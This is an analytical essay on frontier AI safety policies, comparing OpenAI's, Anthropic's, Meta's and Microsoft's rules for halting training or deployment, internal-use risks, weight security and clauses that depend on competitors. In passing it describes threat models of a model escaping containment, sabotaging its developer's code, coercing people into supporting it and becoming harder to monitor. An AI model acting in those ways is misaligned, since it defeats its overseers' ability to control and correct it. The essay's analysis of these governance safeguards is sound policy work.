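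Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, which makes a late finding less likely. It did this with Astra on 7 August 2026, the day after concluding that it could not rule it out and almost four weeks before the model's release. That was early for a release block but late for a development halt, because the company already had a model that might be Critical.

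#### High models inside the company

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest evidence that a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone rates it Critical. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved, so models below that level attacked another company during an internal test. The High tier might not have required misalignment safeguards for that test, because the cyber row requires them only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test is not a deployment in the usual sense.

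Misuse by staff is a similar gap. A model rated High in biology needs misuse safeguards before external deployment, but the table requires none for use by employees. OpenAI relies on security controls to limit who has access, and these do little to stop misuse by employees who are authorized to use the model.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. The company now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Because Sol is rated High, OpenAI has in practice moved an important development safeguard below the Critical threshold. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

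A defender of two tiers can accept all of this. The breach shows that High models need more protection during development, and monitoring provides some of it with much less disruption than a halt. But the defender must then also accept that serious danger before release can begin below Critical. The halt becomes the last of several development safeguards, most of which should start before a model reaches that threshold.

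### The halt clauses of Meta and Microsoft

METR counts Meta and Microsoft, as well as OpenAI, among the companies that have promised to stop development in some circumstances, though Meta and Microsoft define the trigger differently.

Like OpenAI's framework, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) calls for holding back a High model and halting development of a Critical one. But Meta rates a model Critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. An effective safeguard therefore takes a model out of Meta's Critical tier. OpenAI defines Critical by what the model can do, so better safeguards may end the halt but do not change the rating. Meta's rule is also harder to apply to a model the company intends to keep in-house, because the definition refers to a planned deployment.

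In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of the same month, Microsoft promised that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause both development and deployment until its mitigations were sufficient. It did not reserve the halt for a higher capability threshold, so the policy as written avoids OpenAI's gap at High. But it leaves more to the company's judgment, because Microsoft can avoid a pause by concluding that its mitigations are sufficient. METR's count reflects policies as of December 2025, and either company may have changed its clause since.

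### The missing successor to version 2

OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 of its framework by 1 December 2026. On 18 August, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that extended beyond the current one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. It has three risk tiers, and the top ones for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely match the Critical definitions in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve the model for "continued development and internal use". This implies that OpenAI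 could refuse approval, but the document does not explicitly provide for halting development. OpenAI's announcement called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not replace it.

OpenAI has since set out new practices in a series of posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, whatever tier the model is in. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. It also says that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access.

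These practices would close much of the gap at High, because they depend on the stage a model has reached as well as its capabilities. But they are scattered across posts that OpenAI describes as early guidelines or current practice. The table in version 2 still has the old halt clause, and OpenAI has not explained how it relates to the new reviews.

At the end of November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a series of halts for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of several capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The 2023 beta also required safeguards to come before the capability.

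InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become considerably more dangerous without appearing to approach the next threshold.

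## The case for stopping training when security falls short

Whether OpenAI halts training depends on how dangerous a model has become, whereas for Anthropic it depended on which safeguard was not ready. From September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not protect their weights from theft. Missing safeguards against misuse would delay a release but not training. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

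The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state in advance which capabilities they could handle safely, how they would test for them, and whether they would pause if their protections fell behind. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to those who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, a company would halt only if dangerous capabilities appeared. The forum post *RSPs are pauses done right* defended such policies as a concrete alternative to pause campaigners' vaguer demands.

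### Deployment risks and containment risks

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, poses no risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

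At each level, Anthropic separated two kinds of risk. Deployment risks come from customers or employees using a model. Containment risks come from merely possessing one, because a thief might use it to make weapons of mass destruction or the model might escape during internal use. Deployment measures determined when Anthropic could use a model, and containment measures when it could train one.

This division clarifies an otherwise vague promise. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. On its own, "and/or" would leave the choice to the company, much like the "or" in the Seoul commitments. But under the detailed rules, Anthropic could not resume training a model close to the next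 level until the containment measures were in place, although the deployment measures did not have to be.

At ASL-3, containment mostly meant securing the weights against human thieves, because Anthropic thought the model itself would be unlikely to get past even simple defences to steal them. Anthropic also ignored a model's refusals when assigning its level, because anyone with the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

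Anthropic's containment measures also required it to define ASL-4 and write tests for it before first training an ASL-3 model, so a missing definition could have stopped training even if security against theft was adequate. Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 2.1, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels.

Anthropic intended to stop training before a model reached the next danger level. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below that level. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below the level at the next test.

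If a model triggered a test and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume training either by showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a better one, or by putting the measures in place. If the model had already crossed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

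The safety margin proved hard to measure. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict such margins confidently with its techniques. Some tests also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, but a company that doesn't know its margin cannot be sure it will stop training before the model crosses the threshold.

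### The standard that training depended on

In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, "ASL" referred only to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. Each set had a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft, and each capability threshold had its own list of requirements. By version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four capability thresholds.

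| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards (expected, not yet written) |
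| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard and a case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by fitting two years of average progress into one | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a similar case about misaligned goals |

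If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

In the main text, Anthropic wrote that it could deploy and train models above a threshold once it had met the required safeguards and checked that the next thresholds were still far off. Otherwise it would restrict both deployment and further scaling. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it could continue training even if it had not met the Deployment Standard: "We consider implementation of the ASL-3 Security Standard alone sufficient to continue training".

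The footnote was already in version 2.0. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* is a plain-text copy without footnotes, so its readers would find only the broad rule. The footnote should take precedence over the broad rule because it addresses the exact case. It also agrees with version 1.0, under which Anthropic needed only containment measures to resume training.

### Interim measures, withdrawal, deletion and the pause

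Section 6.2 of version 2.2 covers what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately.

Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance but were faster or simpler to set up. If it had not met the Deployment Standard in time, it might block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for some subjects, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. Among the options that were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. If it had not met the Security Standard in time, it might move the model's weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve these measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults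 on policy changes, but the policy did not require either body's consent.

Anthropic promised stronger restrictions if interim measures could not reduce the risk enough. If misuse safeguards were inadequate, it would replace the model with one below the threshold until the original could meet the Deployment Standard. It would delete the weights if security was inadequate. The promise to delete weights was firmer than in version 1.0, which only required executives to consider deletion. Anthropic expected to need such restrictions rarely.

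The pause on training applied alongside these steps, not as a last resort after them. While Anthropic lacked ASL-3 security for a model that required it, it would not train any comparable or stronger model, and it would pause pre-training of any new model that had at least as much effective compute as the restricted one. Training could resume once Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that it was sufficient for the new model.

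In Anthropic's example, the isolated network was a place to store weights. Using one would probably not have ended the pause, because the company tied the restart to meeting the security standard itself. Anthropic could probably have kept the model it had but not trained a better one.

The ban covered all training of comparable models, but the check Anthropic described applied only to pre-training. The company had no measure for gains from fine-tuning and other later work, so it called for a full assessment after every six months of accumulated improvements. A reinforcement learning run that brought a smaller model up to the restricted model's level might have gone unnoticed for months. This gap mattered more as developers relied more on post-training for new capabilities.

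### Use by Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's deployment rules covered employees as well as customers, unlike Google DeepMind's current framework, which requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment.

Version 1.0 had the more specific rules for ASL-3 models. Anthropic would automatically check for misuse by its own staff, and keep the inputs and outputs of all internal use for at least 30 days. It would monitor these logs for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. Anthropic counted RL training as internal use for this purpose, so at least one deployment measure also applied during training.

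In version 2, Anthropic replaced most of these details with broader goals. Systems open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted outsiders, Anthropic instead required both access controls and monitoring. Employees could use a version with weaker safeguards if vetting, logging and other controls gave equivalent assurance.

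If those controls were missing too, staff would presumably have had to stop using the model, because the Deployment Standard covered them. But the instructions for withdrawing a model do not mention staff. Version 2 also has no explicit rule about logging RL runs, and the footnote allowed training to continue based on security alone.

### Why a test before release can come too late

METR's January 2025 post argued more broadly against relying on tests before release. It first contrasted AI with cars and toys, for which testing before sale works because the danger is mainly to the user. METR grants that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it likened the policy to testing cars and aircraft before they reach the market. This comparison understated the policy's scope, since the containment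 measures applied well before any release.

METR objects that possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can harm people who never chose to use it, through theft, insider misuse or unauthorized model actions. Thieves might take the weights and the research secrets needed to build a similar model. METR thinks society would probably not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI, and it warns that an AI agent might persuade or coerce people into supporting the agent. Companies that announce a model only on release expose the public to these risks without its knowledge or consent.

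METR considers dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology a better comparison, because society demands strong security for them long before anyone deploys them. It asks the same of developers whose models could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. The argument is limited to powerful models because storing a model that adds little to what a search engine offers creates little danger. It therefore depends on tests that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

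A test just before release comes too late if the danger begins earlier. By then the weights have existed for some time and staff may have been using the model for months, so the test does little to prevent theft and cannot prevent internal misuse or sabotage that has already happened. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what their models will be able to do, avoid developing models they cannot handle safely, and secure their weights before building more powerful ones. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

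METR thinks testing models before release is likely necessary but not sufficient. It acknowledges that these tests can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It says it emphasizes earlier measures partly because they are much more neglected.

The argument shows that security has to be ready early, but a company could try to improve its security while training continues. It would have to stop training only if the next model would be worth stealing before the security is ready, and it needs a capability threshold to judge that.

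Anthropic also argued, in its 2023 announcement, that the threat of a pause would encourage it to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow further scaling. In the meantime, it could use its best existing models to help with the work. If other developers adopted similar rules, they might compete to solve these problems first.

The launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 gives this argument some support. Anthropic was already preparing ASL-3 safeguards in 2023. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, the company decided to apply the safeguards to its next, most advanced model as a precaution. It activated both ASL-3 standards when it launched Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The company did prepare early, but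 a release block could have had the same effect, because Anthropic would also have needed both standards to release a model above the threshold.

### A secure model without misuse safeguards

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can guide a biology student through making a weapon. The model's refusals are easy to bypass and the classifiers for catching dangerous requests don't work yet, but security is good enough to keep out the attackers who would want the weights. Should the developer stop training?

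METR considered nearly the same case in 2023. A developer that could not reliably prevent users from getting help with biological weapons would have to not deploy the model, "including internally". If it could not prevent theft of the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and avoid developing more models with such capabilities. Like Anthropic, METR tied the halt in development to inadequate security.

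Both were right, at least where misuse and theft are the main dangers. Customers cannot misuse a model that they cannot reach. The developer can also limit access to the few employees who need the model for testing and training, and monitor them. Further training does not give customers or employees more access, so stopping it would not protect anyone from misuse. A complete halt would also prevent the developer from training better refusals.

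If a developer has excellent misuse safeguards but poor security, blocking release would still leave the weights exposed, and a thief could easily remove the refusals. Further training would give the thief a more capable model. Stopping training avoids this, but the developer still has to protect or delete the weights it already has, which is why Anthropic combined the pause with isolation and deletion.

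Permission to continue training the secure model has limits. If the model reached CBRN-4, its weights would be valuable to a state weapons programme, and security that kept out criminals might no longer be enough. Anthropic addressed this by requiring security sufficient for the new, stronger model. The developer would therefore have to keep testing during training, and stop if the security was no longer sufficient. In 2023, Anthropic expected that ASL-4 security would need new research and multiple years of advance planning, so a pause at that level could last a long time.

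### Two objections from Anthropic's own changelog

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the CBRN-3 danger involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. If that is correct, misuse safeguards matter more than security at this threshold, and stopping training over weak security looks less urgent.

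This is a good reason to work hard on misuse safeguards before release. It doesn't show that training should depend on them, because an unreleased model has no public users who could jailbreak it. A thief could also publish the weights, so a single theft could give many people an unguarded model.

AI R&D-4 poses a harder problem because, as Anthropic wrote in the changelog, the danger at this threshold generally comes from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company rather than from theft. The Security Standard addresses attempts to steal the weights, so it would not necessarily stop a model with legitimate access to the company's code from tampering with that code.

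Anthropic required a separate case about misaligned goals for models at AI R&D-4, but the pause clause mentioned only the Security Standard. Under the broader rule in the main text, a missing case would have restricted further scaling. The footnote on continuing training waived only the Deployment Standard, so the case was still required. On the most consistent reading, Anthropic would have had to stop training such a model if it could not make this case, even with excellent security. But Anthropic did not state this explicitly in the section on what to stop.

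The timing of the insider change also weakens confidence in the rule. Anthropic narrowed its Security Standard in the same month that it first declared the standard active. Its reasoning may have been sound, since few employees could have stolen the weights. Still, if a company can revise the condition for a pause just as it takes effect, it can avoid pausing more easily by changing the condition than by meeting it. Changes needed approval from Anthropic's board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not from anyone outside the company's governance structure.

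### Exceptions for reckless competitors

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception. Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but only in consultation with governments. One example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not justify an exception, and Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable to build one of its own.

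By version 2.2, the exception was wider. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

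METR had suggested a similar exception in 2023, but with stricter conditions. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation. If it then continued scaling, it would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

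## The case for halting only when other developers do the same

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when security fell short. It now promises to halt only in situations that depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI has had a narrower rule about competitors since April 2025. In November 2026, it proposed capability thresholds that no leading developer should cross without adequate safeguards.

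### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
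| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | The same for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
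| Automated research, including AI research | Complete ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and its misuse safeguards, and publish reports | Neither states nor the company's own insiders could use the model for catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, it promises only to work on the projects in the middle column, while it recommends that developers demonstrate a result. It could finish all of them and still have weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

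In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic's baseline used to be strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The baseline is now lower, and Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but none of the safeguards it already had.

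Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can produce real work, although Anthropic chose the goal and ran the comparison itself.

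### A halt that lasts as long as the lead

Anthropic's clearest remaining promise to halt is in an appendix on competitors. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it either had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

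The second escape clause severely limits the halt. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs a year to build adequate security. After stopping for about four months, it could resume under this clause with the security unfinished. The clause may also rarely apply. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies also usually lack clear evidence about their rivals' unreleased models.

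Anthropic aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in version 3.4 the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Neither statement requires a pause. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its unconditional commitments.

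### The first finding that a threshold had been met

The threshold for automated AI research soon became more than hypothetical. Anthropic's models would meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice its earlier rate and automation was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

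On 10 November 2026, in a document for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one a trend.

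Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to restrict further training after such a finding unless it had at least ASL-4 security. Under version 3.4, the same finding requires the security research, logging, testing and reports in the table. It might also trigger the promise about a significant lead, but that promise requires a highly capable model, and a forecast about the pace of progress doesn't identify one. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

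At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as voluntary. Anthropic was therefore willing to stop some training alone, but outsiders could not have predicted from its policy when it would do so.

### How Risk Reports cover unreleased models

Anthropic has mainly replaced the old promise with the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company assesses the total risk from its models, compares its safeguards with its recommendations for the industry, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing.

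A report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has analysed publicly.

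An internal model that is more dangerous only because it is better at designing weapons would not trigger either rule. The 30 days also start when Anthropic makes its determination, which could be well after staff start using the model. For internal deployments between two reports, Anthropic promises to explain afterwards how it made the decision. It had some kind of prior check by August, since its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviews before internal deployment, but it does not have to report on a model before using it.

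The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for one.

An early outside review shows the value and limits of these reports. METR saw a private version of the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor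 of 1.97, just under the required doubling, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Competition therefore limits the transparency that Anthropic offers in place of a promise to halt.

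### Why a lone halt might increase the risk

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused falls behind, can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models, and has less influence on everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

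Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how that influence is supposed to work. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company. He concedes that it also works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

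The argument against halting alone is much stronger when the halt would be long, because a company that slips only a month or two behind still has strong models to study and can still attract good candidates. A company that stays ahead to make AI safer may also speed up the field's progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

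When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it also explained the change by saying that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from the tests that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act, but uncertain findings made a weak case for action.

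A company that must halt on reaching a threshold also has a reason to interpret unclear results as falling below it. And a single company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards at higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that its level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, made several of these points himself, according to Williams and Freund. He emphasized how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and said that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". He also said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

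The main problem with the argument is that any developer can use it. Each company can think its competitors are less careful and conclude that stopping would be irresponsible. If they all reason this way, none of them halts, even if they all agree that training has become too dangerous. Anthropic's recommendations would solve this if everyone adopted them, but someone has to persuade or require them to do so.

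A halt by one developer might help persuade others to halt. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted collective action. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies deployment anyway.

They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception for competitors, which would have rewarded the company for understating how much risk it added. They preferred a third course, dropping the promise openly and adding other measures. They especially valued the reporting on internal models, which they said no other frontier company did in a structured way. Their judgment depends partly on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case. Someone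 who thought it would have paused would see dropping the promise as a much greater loss.

They also thought Anthropic's own logic meant it should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since outlined a law that would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer the company would be willing to wait if its competitors had to wait too.

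### Whether the earlier promise was binding

Many people had understood the earlier policy as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic had called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, failed to correct that impression, and lost some people's trust as a result. They worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will now weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

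In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of responsible scaling policies, under which developers would delay deployment or development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying", but accepted another commenter's point that the same text discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government policy to bring about change.

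The critics had good reason to consider the 2023 promise binding, because its only exception was for an extreme emergency. Version 2.2 had a wider exception that made the promise conditional on competitors, but Anthropic had still stated the promise explicitly, not merely "implied" it.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar exception. Section 4.3 covers cases where another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk of severe harm whatever OpenAI does, and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened, it may lower its requirements for that capability.

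It may do so only on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is closer to Anthropic's old policy than its new one, because OpenAI starts from its full requirements and needs a specific event before it lowers them. The public acknowledgement would also give critics something definite to challenge. But the third condition is weak if the other company has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could drop most of its own safeguards and still be more protective. The first condition has to prevent that, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

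The clause concerns the strength of safeguards and does not mention the halt for Critical models. It could still shorten such a halt, because a lower standard for safeguards would be easier to meet.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds meant to let developers be cautious without losing ground to one another. They want the first threshold to focus on monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call for limits on how much more capable than people AI becomes. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

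OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in May 2023 that developers might collectively agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. The new proposal would link progress to evidence about safeguards, which is a better basis for deciding whether to stop or continue than an annual limit.

However, OpenAI leaves most of the rule undefined. It gives no value for the first threshold and no test of whether a model is monitorable enough. It also doesn't say who would judge a developer's evidence, or whether "progress" means training a stronger model, using it internally or releasing it. OpenAI favours perplexity as part of the measure. Developers can calculate perplexity during pre-training, which suggests a limit on training, but OpenAI doesn't say so in the post.

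Verification is another problem, because rivals who agreed to stop at a threshold would each need to know that the others had not secretly passed it. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom.

OpenAI also doesn't say what it would do if a competitor crossed a threshold without safeguards, and it doesn't promise to stop at the first threshold while it waits for others to agree. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and it asks other developers to make the same commitment, but it attaches no test to that commitment. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman is quoted calling the proposal "a high-level idea" and saying the details would matter a lot.

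Amodei's proposed law is clearer about enforcement. He wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Rivals subject to the law could not gain by ignoring it, although developers in other countries still could.

### Competition over release and over training

Competition is a fairly good reason to release a model if an equivalent is already public, as Google DeepMind's reasoning about rivals suggests, but it is no reason to release one with a dangerous capability that no public model has.

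One company can evidently withstand a release block alone, at least for a while. The block does little harm to its safety research, because its researchers can still study the model. The company loses revenue and perhaps customers, which may eventually limit what it can afford to train. But Anthropic held its first Mythos model back from general release in the spring and still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, and OpenAI replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within two months.

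A training halt damages a company's position more than a blocked release does. Its researchers no longer have the strongest models to study, and the delay carries over to later models. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" for this reason. But he also said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. A company that halted briefly on its own might well lose its place among American developers without giving China the lead.

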